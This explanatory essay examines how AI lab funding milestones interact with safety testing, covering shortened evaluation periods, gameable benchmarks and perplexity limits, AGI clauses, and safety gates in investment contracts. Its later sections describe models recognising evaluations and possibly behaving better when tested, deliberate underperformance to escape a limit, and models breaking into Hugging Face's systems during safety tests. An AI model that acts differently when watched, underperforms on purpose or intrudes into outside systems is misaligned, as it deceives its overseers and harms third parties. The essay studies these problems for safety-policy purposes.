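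### How long do outside testers get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply reduced the time for safety tests. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now had "just days", according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had six months of testing before its release in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

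OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient, and its head of safety systems said it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Critics also objected that testers had examined unfinished versions of models. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the released ones, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Faster tests can find as much in less time, but that doesn't answer the complaint that OpenAI had not repeated some of its most demanding tests on its newer models. In those tests, OpenAI trains a model further to see whether it could help make a biological weapon.

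Safety documents have also arrived late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the testing times that labs and testers have disclosed. An AI model compiled the list and miclchen spot-checked it, so some entries may be wrong. METR and SecureBio are independent organisations that test models for dangerous abilities, and the AI Security Institute is part of the British government.

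| Model | Release | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
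| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew between 2024 and August 2025, which is evidence against a steady decline in testing time. But most of the testing periods in the table are far shorter than the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for AI companies describes as appropriate for most kinds of serious risk. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it wanted to run would have taken too long. The table covers only outside testers, and a lab's own staff may have tested a model for much longer.

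By July 2026, some testers again said they had days instead of weeks to test a model, and many had to share limited access with other testers (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". Testers' public reports may therefore be milder than their private views. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI also gave METR unusually deep access, including to a version of the model without the normal safeguards.

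People who described the shorter tests in 2025 blamed competition with Google, Meta and others. No known funding condition at the time required OpenAI to release a model by a certain date. Google was also late with its safety report, even though it has no investor milestones to meet.

### Model releases and money in the same months

The next table sets some of the two labs' releases beside their funding. It leaves out many smaller events.

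| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | GPT-4.5 (February); SoftBank's agreement (March); o3 (April) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February); $3.5 billion funding round (March) |
| August–September 2025 | GPT-5 (August); Nvidia's letter of intent (September) | $13 billion funding round and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September) |
| October–December 2025 | AMD's warrant (October); GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November); SoftBank pays the rest (December) | Microsoft's and Nvidia's promises, and Claude Opus 4.5 (November) |
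| February 2026 | Amazon and Nvidia invest | Claude Opus 4.6; a large funding round |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Limited release of Mythos; Amazon's and Google's promises |
| June–July 2026 | Confidential filing for a listing (June); GPT-5.6 for selected partners (June), then the public (July); Amazon finishes paying (July) | |
| September–November 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra halted while OpenAI seeks new money (September) | Stock market listing (November) |

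Labs often announce funding close to a model release, as they would even if the two were unrelated. If a lab released six models a year at random times, there would be a 63% chance that at least one fell within thirty days of any given funding announcement. A strong model can also attract customers and investors, so a release may lead to funding instead of resulting from it. And companies negotiate for weeks or months before they announce a deal, so the announcement date is weak evidence of when a lab felt pressure.

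OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and Amazon finished paying its $50 billion by the end of that month. These dates are weak evidence that the launch met Amazon's secret milestone, because Amazon had bought a large part of the shares before the end of June and the US government had influenced the launch date. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to approve each GPT-5.6 customer individually because of security concerns. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) adds that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models for similar reasons.

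Better evidence would be a launch schedule that a lab wrote before signing a milestone contract. If the lab later moved a launch forward to just before the payment deadline, and cut testing instead of features to meet the new date, the contract would be the most likely cause.

### Anthropic held back Mythos and still raised money

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available. That month, Amazon and Google promised Anthropic up to $65 billion between them.

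This is strong evidence against the idea that a lab must release its best model to get funding. Anthropic gave up sales, at least for a while, and suffered no visible penalty from investors. It may even have benefited, because a model considered too dangerous to sell is good advertising for a lab's research. Investors can judge an unreleased model through a private demonstration, and Amazon and Google were among the organisations with direct access to Mythos.

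But investors had other reasons to pay. The Decoder's *Google pours up to $40 billion into ChatGPT rival Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's sales were already running at more than $30 billion a year, and that Dario Amodei justified the deals by pointing to demand for Claude. A lab without a popular product might have found it harder to hold back its best model. Anthropic's shortage of computing power also made a wide release less attractive.

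The Mythos case shows that a lab can put safety ahead of a launch when it can afford to wait, but it is weaker evidence about deadlines. Anthropic restricted Mythos before it had announced Google's revenue targets, and no known payment would have expired if it waited. Testing the prediction in the $30 million example would require a case in which a lab found a serious problem shortly before a large payment lapsed.

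OpenAI had more to lose when it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns in September 2026 (Smith, 2026, *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch*; Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*). It was looking for new investors that month, so implicit staging should have pushed it towards a launch. Either this pressure was too weak or it was partly reversed, since investors may also fear the lawsuits and regulation that a dangerous model could bring.

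### Models that only the lab uses

If investors accept a private demonstration as proof that a lab has met a capability milestone, the lab can collect the funding before the public or any outside tester sees the model. That removes one reason to rush the release, but the lab may instead rush training and early use by its own staff. A revenue milestone still requires customers, and therefore some kind of release.

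METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that labs' safety policies focus too much on release. A powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the lab, if someone steals it, an employee misuses it or the model itself behaves badly. Testing at release makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who buy them. During OpenAI's safety tests in July 2026, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, responded that public release is "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios. He and some other evaluators want outsiders to test models during training.

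Labs also rely more and more on their own models. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output for every day of human work. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that labs have often not applied safeguards to models they use internally.

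This weakens the case for judging a lab by how long it waits before a release. Suppose $8 million of the $20 million of expected harm in the testing example came from the lab's own use of the model, which began the day training ended. Delaying the release wouldn't prevent any of that harm, so the first week of testing would remove only $1.2 million, and the lab would release the model after two weeks instead of seven. To reduce the $8 million, it would have to test the model before its own researchers started using it. A lab that had to give investors a demonstration by the end of the month would have a reason not to wait.

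## Who decides whether a milestone has been met, and can it be gamed?

Both a lab and its investors have reason to game a milestone. A lab that demonstrates a model in private can choose what investors see, and it can improve its result without improving the model. An investor can delay accepting a result that would oblige it to pay. Gaming is harder when the contract names a test, specifies how to run it and appoints an outside judge, but precise terms can fail when circumstances change.

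### Making an early result look better

A founder has the most reason to make her company look better than it is just before her investor decides whether to keep funding it. A lab might train its model on questions that resemble the investor's test, or offer customers discounts to sign before the quarter ends. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) shows how a convertible security, which its holder can keep as a loan or exchange for shares in the company, can discourage this.

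Under such a contract, if the result is weak, the investor stops paying. If the result is fair, the investor pays but remains a lender, and the founder keeps whatever the company is worth beyond its debt. If the result is excellent, the investor converts its loan into equity and takes a large part of the company's growth. Window dressing therefore makes the investor less likely to stop paying but more likely to convert.

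In a hypothetical example, the founder gains nothing if the investor stops funding the company, $50 million if the investor remains a lender, and $20 million if the investor converts its loan to equity.

| | Investor stops | Investor remains a lender | Investor converts | Founder's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest results | 20% | 60% | 20% | $34 million |
| Window dressing | 10% | 40% | 50% | $30 million |

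The founder does better by being honest. If she instead held a fixed stake worth $40 million whenever the investor kept paying, she would earn $32 million by being honest and $36 million by window dressing. *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (Cornelli and Yosha, 1997), an earlier version of the paper, finds that a founder always manipulates the signal under a plain mix of debt and shares.

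The threat of conversion deters a founder from window dressing only if she expects to lose from conversion. A founder who believes in her company may expect to lose, but one who knows it is failing can gain. Suppose her company owes the investor $60 million and she knows it will never be worth more than that. If the investor remains a lender, she gets nothing. If window dressing persuades the investor to swap the loan for 70% of the shares, she keeps the other 30%, worth up to $18 million.

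The threat is probably weak at frontier labs too. If Amazon's notes from Anthropic convert at a valuation far below the company's current one, Amazon would want to convert them regardless of the next test's result. A plain milestone payment has no such restraint. Amazon owed OpenAI the same $35 billion, at the same share price, whether OpenAI met the secret milestone honestly or gamed it.

### Who could declare AGI?

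Microsoft and OpenAI have repeatedly changed who decides whether OpenAI has built AGI, and what depends on that decision. Under the original terms, Microsoft had rights only to pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board decided when AGI had arrived. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original AGI clause as rather vague and under OpenAI's sole control. An early declaration would have let OpenAI keep its most valuable technology from Microsoft, but a hostile one was risky because OpenAI relied on Microsoft's money and computers.

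The Information reported in December 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed the year before that OpenAI would have AGI once it had built systems able to earn about $100 billion in profit. This protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI, since OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year. But profit is a poor measure of intelligence, because a useful but unremarkable product could eventually reach the threshold, and a model able to do most human jobs could miss it if competition kept its price low. The definition also left room for argument, because nobody can audit profits that a system is able to earn but hasn't earned yet.

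In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reports that OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, according to the announcement quoted in programmer Simon Willison's history of the AGI clause.

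OpenAI therefore still had a reason to declare early. If it owed Microsoft, say, 20% of $30 billion in annual revenue, a favorable verdict one year sooner would have saved it $6 billion. The panel could stop this by rejecting a false declaration. But it could rule only after OpenAI had made a declaration, so it couldn't stop OpenAI from delaying one. OpenAI might have preferred to wait if it feared that announcing AGI would bring stricter regulation.

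OpenAI and Microsoft said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whit had been reached had not changed. In April they removed the main financial reason to declare AGI early. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. The announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, so it is unclear whether a declaration could still affect Microsoft's rights to research methods.

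When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it declared the AGI era based on one test score, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration could have been the first step towards ending the payments, but those terms had since changed, and a declaration could no longer save OpenAI that money.

### Two official scores for the same model

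GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model has to work out without instructions. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize, which runs the test, also gives the model a score of 62.7% and says it is not claiming that the model is AGI.

The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The harness adapted for OpenAI also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and compresses long conversations. The gap persisted in the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 100% with the adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

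If an investor had promised $600 million for a score of 80% without naming a harness, the lab could have demanded the money and the investor could have refused to pay, each citing an official score. Even if the contract had named the standard harness, the score would still have depended on how much reasoning the testers asked for. GPT-6 Astra's score on that harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% across reasoning settings.

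There is a case for each harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that an earlier model scored poorly because the official harness lacked features like those in the adapted one. Customers can use such features, so a score that includes them may better predict how useful the model is. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies, and now publishes both results. But a company can choose which result to advertise, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cited the 99.9% score when introducing the model.

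A lab can also repeat a test until it passes by luck. Suppose a model can solve 78% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the milestone is 80% on a random set of 500. The model has about a 15% chance of passing on one attempt, but a 56% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with fresh tasks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 versions of its models on a public ranking before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores varied only by luck, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average.

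Contamination can also inflate scores, because a model that saw the test questions during training may remember answers instead of working them out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that ARC Prize tries to limit this by reporting top scores only on tasks it doesn't publish. That may not be enough. When ARC Prize tested a Gemini 3 model in 2025, the model's reasoning used the number-to-colour code that ARC tasks use, though the testers hadn't supplied it. This suggests that the model's training data included ARC tasks, perhaps without Google intending it, since people discuss them all over the internet. Testers also can't easily keep questions secret from a lab whose models run only on its own servers, because they have to send the questions there.

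According to Understanding AI, about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, an older and widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. A 95% milestone would therefore reward a lab for memorising wrong answers. Newer tests can become too easy before a milestone falls due. Frontier models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. A 50% target would have looked very demanding then, but GPT-6 Astra passed it six months later, even with the standard harness.

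### Could perplexity be a better yardstick?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that avoids some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and gives a probability to each possible next token. For a passage of N tokens,

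log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69. Better models have lower scores.

Pachocki wanted to use perplexity to set limits on training, not to decide payments. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

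The measure can show progress even in models that already answer every question on an ordinary test correctly, and a lab can compute it on text that the model has never seen. OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own private code to compare 13 of its models (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). But outsiders can't check a score on private code, and OpenAI acknowledged that the sample was small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

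Scores from different labs aren't directly comparable either, because labs divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, so that the sum in brackets is −90 for both. If the first lab divides the passage into 100 tokens, its model's log-perplexity is 0.90. If the second divides it into 130, its model's log-perplexity is 0.69, and that model appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Labs could largely solve this by measuring perplexity per character on the same text.

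In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic with objections that are harder to fix. Labs measure perplexity after pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, so they miss what it gains later from reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing tasks well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

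| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. The Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that a lab could change its training so that the perplexity looked worse but the finished model was no weaker, and so escape the limit while giving up almost nothing. For example, it might move some text training to after the measurement. Labs might also rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions.

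Evidence from outside the two companies partly supports Kaplan, who works for a competitor. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models that anyone can download. Capability scores rose about half as fast among models with the same perplexity as they did at the frontier of such models. If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov doesn't assume, a perplexity limit could slow progress by half at most. These objections count mainly against using perplexity alone, and Pachocki proposed combining it with other measurements.

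Perplexity is harder to game when it triggers a payment than when it triggers a limit. A lab paid for low perplexity has to make its model look better, which is difficult if the test text is secret, whereas a lab facing a limit has to make its model look worse, and almost any capable model can do badly on purpose. A measure good enough for a capability milestone may therefore be a poor basis for a safety condition.

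### When the payer gains from failure

An investor or buyer who must pay when a milestone is met may be better off if it is missed. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a maker of surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion in cash. It promised Auris's shareholders up to $2.35 billion more, tied to FDA milestones for two of its robots, but none of the milestones was met, according to Arnold & Porter's *Efforts and Earnouts* (2026).

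Johnson & Johnson controlled the work after buying Auris and was already developing a robot of its own. It had promised to use commercially reasonable efforts, which the contract defined by how the company treated its own priority devices. Fortis Advisors, representing Auris's former shareholders, sued, and in 2024 a Delaware judge awarded them more than $1 billion. The judge found that Johnson & Johnson had broken its promise and had also committed fraud during the negotiations, according to Potter Anderson's *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*. The definition helped the shareholders because a court could compare how the company treated Auris's robots with how it treated its own products.

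In January 2026, almost seven years after the purchase, Delaware's highest court upheld most of the decision but reversed about $300 million of the damages (Quinn Emanuel, *Delaware Supreme Court Applies Plain Language of Merger Agreement*, 2026). One milestone required a particular type of FDA clearance, and the FDA later decided that the robot needed a different type. The trial judge had ruled that the implied covenant of good faith, which courts use to fill gaps in contracts, required Johnson & Johnson to pursue the new route instead. The higher court refused to rewrite the milestone because the parties could have foreseen the change and provided for it. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Fortis, puts the final judgment at about $811 million, roughly a third of what Johnson & Johnson had promised.

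Bristol-Myers Squibb's purchase of Celgene, also in 2019, shows how much can depend on a date. Celgene's shareholders were to receive another $6.4 billion if the FDA approved all three of a group of drugs by set deadlines. The FDA approved one of them, liso-cel, 36 days after its deadline of 31 December 2020, and the shareholders lost the whole sum.

BioSpace's *Celgene Shareholders Hit BMS with Fresh Lawsuit for Allegedly Dodging CVR Payments* reports that a bank acting for the shareholders accuses Bristol-Myers of delaying on purpose, in breach of its promise to make "Diligent Efforts". The company certainly had a motive, because a drug with sales of $1 billion a year would lose only about $100 million in sales over 36 days, far less than the $6.4 billion payment the company would avoid. That doesn't prove it delayed on purpose, and BioPharma Dive reports that the FDA had found problems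 at two factories that were going to make the drug. In December 2025 a judge ruled that Bristol-Myers must defend the case (Bloomberg Law, *Bristol-Myers to Face $6.7 Billion Celgene Deal Payout Suit*, 2025), but didn't decide whether the company had delayed.

Investors could also keep a frontier lab from meeting a milestone, especially if they supply its computing capacity. Amazon could postpone its funding for Anthropic by delivering capacity late, but this would also postpone the fees Anthropic pays for it. Google could make its revenue targets for Anthropic harder to reach by limiting the chips Anthropic needs to serve customers, though nothing suggests that it has.

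Unlike Johnson & Johnson, a lab's investor gets new shares in return for a milestone payment. If Google can buy shares at an old, low valuation, it should want Anthropic to succeed. But the incentive can reverse if a lab's value falls. An investor who must pay $600 million for shares now worth $400 million would save $200 million if the lab missed its target, and the lab would probably need the money most then.

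### Writing a milestone that is harder to game

The table revises the $600 million milestone for a model that scores 80% on a programming test. Both versions are invented.

| Term | Loose version | Tighter version |
|---|---|---|
| Test | A leading programming test | Version 2 of a named test, using 500 unpublished tasks |
| Set-up | The lab's best result | A named harness, a fixed spending limit and the same model that customers use |
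| Attempts | No limit | Two, with both scores reported |
| Judge | The lab | An outside tester whom both sides choose, and pay the same fee whatever the result |
| Effort | Reasonable efforts by both sides | The investor supplies chips to the lab as promptly as to its own AI teams |
| Deadline | No payment if the lab is a day late | The payment falls by 1% for each day of delay |

Under the last term, Celgene's shareholders would have received about $4.1 billion of their $6.4 billion, and a delay of a few days would have saved Bristol-Myers much less. Either side should also be able to call in the tester. Under the AGI clause of October 2025, the panel had to wait for OpenAI to declare AGI.

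Tighter terms leave less room for changes outside the parties' control, as the Auris shareholders found when the FDA changed its requirements. A programming test could become obsolete, or its owner could stop running it. The contract could let the tester choose the closest substitute, but this would give the tester more discretion and both sides more reason to lobby the tester. It would still be better than having no provision, since the Delaware decision suggests that courts won't add one later.

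Even a well-written milestone is of limited use to a lab that can't wait for a court to enforce it. Auris's shareholders could go almost seven years without their money, but a lab with a year's cash would fail long before then. The lab would be safer if the investor placed the $600 million with a bank before the test, with instructions to release it within days of the tester's verdict.

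## Could safety be made a condition of payment?

An investor can add a safety bonus to the capability payment, or make the whole payment depend on passing a safety test, known as a gate. A gate is stronger because a lab can give up a small bonus to collect a larger capability payment, but it can't get paid without passing the gate. However, a gate works only if a careless lab is fairly likely to fail it, which has become harder to ensure as AI models have got better at recognising tests. NASA's experience with spacecraft also suggests that a payer may weaken its own safety conditions when it badly wants the work to go ahead.

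### A bonus or a gate

Say an investor will pay a lab $30 million when its next model reaches a capability target. Testing the model properly would cost the lab $6 million in staff time, computing power and lost sales, and the lab could save that money by skimping on the tests. Before the investor pays, an outside reviewer looks for dangerous flaws that proper testing would have removed.

With a bonus, the lab gets the $30 million whether or not the model passes the review, and another $5 million if it passes. With a gate, the lab gets the $30 million only if the model passes. The table shows how much the lab should expect to lose by skimping on testing, if a properly tested model always passes.

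| Chance that the reviewer catches skimping | Expected loss with the bonus | Expected loss with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.5 million | $3 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $6 million |
| 50% | $2.5 million | $15 million |
| 100% | $5 million | $30 million |

A lab gains by skimping on safety work whenever the expected loss is less than the $6 million it saves. The bonus is too small to deter this even if the reviewer catches every case. The gate deters it only if the chance of detection is above 20%. If a skimped model passes nine times in ten, the lab expects to lose only $3 million, so it still gains by skimping.

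A $30 million bonus would deter skimping on safety as well as the gate does, but it would cost the investor twice as much. In the multitask model, a bonus rewards safety effort separately, whereas a gate makes capability effort worth nothing without safety effort.

Real tests sometimes fail good models too. If q is the chance that a skimped model fails, f is the chance that a properly tested one fails, T is the tranche and S is what the lab saves by skimping, the gate deters skimping when

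(q − f)T > S

If one in ten properly tested models failed, the chance of catching an inadequately tested one would have to be above 30% instead of 20%, because a lab that might lose the money even after proper testing has less to lose by skimping on it.

A gate also needs a flexible deadline. If proper testing would run past the date when the $30 million expires, the lab loses the money whether or not it tests, so the gate gives it no reason to test.

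### What would the safety test measure?

A poorly chosen safety condition could be a second capability milestone. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability. They combined 12 ability tests into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated that score with the models' results on each safety benchmark.

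The ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. MT-Bench, a test of how well a model's answers match human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with the capability score, so it measured ability at least as well as a typical ability test. A lab could therefore pass an MT-Bench gate by training a bigger model. An investor could require every test in a gate to have a correlation with the capability score below 40%, which Ren and colleagues counted as low. But a test that meets this requirement may still not measure safety.

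The models in that study are now long out of date, so anyone using its figures to choose a test would first have to repeat the calculation with current models. The larger change since 2024 is that even a well-chosen test may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use, because the model may recognise that it is being tested.

In 2024 the evidence that models can tell tests from real use was partly anecdotal. During one test, Claude 3 Opus suggested in its response that an odd sentence had been inserted to check whether it was paying attention. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) have since measured the ability in *EvalDetectBench*, which showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each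 did better than the same company's older ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier to read the internal activity of six models and found signs of the distinction in all of them.

A model's output seldom mentions that it has recognised a test. The think tank IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes trials by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Its output mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A reviewer who relied on these mentions would miss most cases.

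It is less clear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

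Whether the $30 million gate works depends on the answer. Suppose the review would catch a skimmed model half the time if the model recognised none of the tests, but the model recognises 80% of them. If it always behaves well when it recognises a test, the chance of detection falls to 10% (0.5 × 0.2), and the gate fails. If recognising a test doesn't change its behaviour, the chance stays at 50%, and the gate works easily. The gate stops working once the model changes its behaviour on more than three-quarters of the tests it recognises. This can happen even if the lab doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

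Reviewers have a partial remedy for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Hua and colleagues trained a model to do this, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. An outside reviewer would need access to the model's internals to do the same, and the funding contract would have to guarantee that access.

### Bonuses for low accident rates

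Transocean, the drilling company that owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, paid its executives a safety bonus for 2010. In April of that year the rig exploded, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees, and causing a huge oil spill. According to Transocean's *Form 10-K/A*, a report to US regulators, a quarter of the executives' annual bonus depended on safety, and the formula put that portion at 115% of its target.

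Half of the formula was the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours worked. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours that year at a rate of 0.74, or about 150 cases, so the nine deaths were only 6% of the total. The other half gave each incident points for how serious it could have been, with 30 points for a potential death. If the company scored each of the nine deaths separately, they contributed 270 of the 7,133 points. Slightly fewer dropped tools and minor injuries on other rigs could easily offset the deaths' effect on the score.

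After four deaths in 2009, a committee of the board withheld the executives' entire bonus, in effect applying a safety gate. After a much worse 2010, it cancelled only the half of the safety payout that depended on the injury rate, which left 67.4% of the target. That inconsistency is a good reason to write a gate into the contract instead of leaving it to anyone's discretion.

*Bonuses come first at Transocean* (Barr, 2011) reports that the company told its shareholders 2010 was the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". US regulators asked Transocean to disclose how the disaster had scored on the severity measure. After the public outcry, the executives said they would give their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families (Dittrick, *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*).

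Similarly, an AI lab's models might give fewer harmful answers on average in the same year that one of them helped someone carry out a serious attack. The financing terms therefore need a separate condition for severe harm, which good results elsewhere can't offset.

Bonuses for low injury rates might also encourage people to hide injuries. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Congress's audit office, begins with the 2005 explosion that killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery. The refinery paid bonuses for low injury rates, and an independent panel later found that workers were afraid to report risks. The auditors found only six studies of how incentive schemes affected safety. Two looked at whether such schemes discouraged reporting, and neither found a link.

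Several experts still suspected that safety rewards discourage workers from reporting injuries. They told the auditors that workers may keep quiet when an injury is minor or easy to hide and the reward is fairly large (Insurance Journal, 2012). Two studies are too few to settle the matter. A fall in reported injuries from ten to seven could mean that three fewer people were hurt or that three didn't report their injuries. Comparing minor injuries with deaths and amputations, which are hard to conceal, would help distinguish the two explanations. An AI lab's staff may have even more opportunity to hide problems, because nobody outside the company sees what a model does during training.

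### Paying for the work instead of the result

The GAO review separates schemes that reward low injury rates from schemes that reward safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard. An investor could likewise pay a lab for finishing a list of safety tests, giving outsiders a month's access to the model, and repairing every severe flaw that anyone finds. The lab would then have no reason to hide a flaw, since finding one wouldn't cost it the payment.

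A lab could still do the work badly by running a thousand easy tests that it expected the model to pass. To prevent this, the reviewer could train three copies of the model, each with a different hidden flaw, and require the lab to find at least two of the flaws. In the example of the clean safety reports, a careful search caught a flaw 90% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. At those rates, a careful lab would pass 97% of the time and a careless lab 10% of the time.

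With a $30 million tranche at stake, a careless lab would therefore expect to lose about $26 million more than a careful one, far more than the $6 million it saves. But the hidden flaws would have to resemble real ones. A lab might also search the copies thoroughly and then neglect the model it planned to sell. The reviewer could reduce that risk by mixing the copies with the real model and not telling the lab which was which.

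### More time before release, and less money until later

Extending the deadline would remove much of the pressure to release a model with a known flaw. In the earlier example of a lab four weeks into testing, a two-week extension would cut the cost of the repair from $32 million to $2 million, and the lab would repair the flaw.

The extension should apply only to the safety gate, because a lab that was behind on capability work would otherwise have a reason to seek one just to gain time. The lab would still have to reach the capability target by the original date, but would have longer to pass the review. The reviewer would confirm that the flaw was real and decide how long the repair should take. This would also protect a lab whose repair makes the model slightly less capable, since the lab would already have met the target.

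The investor could also hold back part of the tranche until the model had been in use for a while. Suppose it pays $20 million after the review and the other $10 million two years later if there has been no serious incident. If the lab skimps on testing, its model has a 90% chance of passing the review and then a 40% chance of causing an incident, while a properly tested model always passes and causes none. A lab that tests properly collects the full $30 million, while one that skimps collects $23.4 million on average (0.9 × [$20 million + 0.6 × $10 million]). Skimping therefore loses the lab an average of $6.6 million, which is just enough to deter it, instead of the $3 million it would lose if the whole tranche were paid after the review.

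A holdback is easier to enforce than a right to reclaim money, which the lab may already have spent on chips. But it gives the lab little extra reason to prevent rare disasters. If skimping on safety adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe, a $10 million holdback adds only $0.1 million to the lab's expected loss. It also gives the lab a reason to conceal incidents, just as bonuses for low injury rates give workers a reason to conceal injuries.

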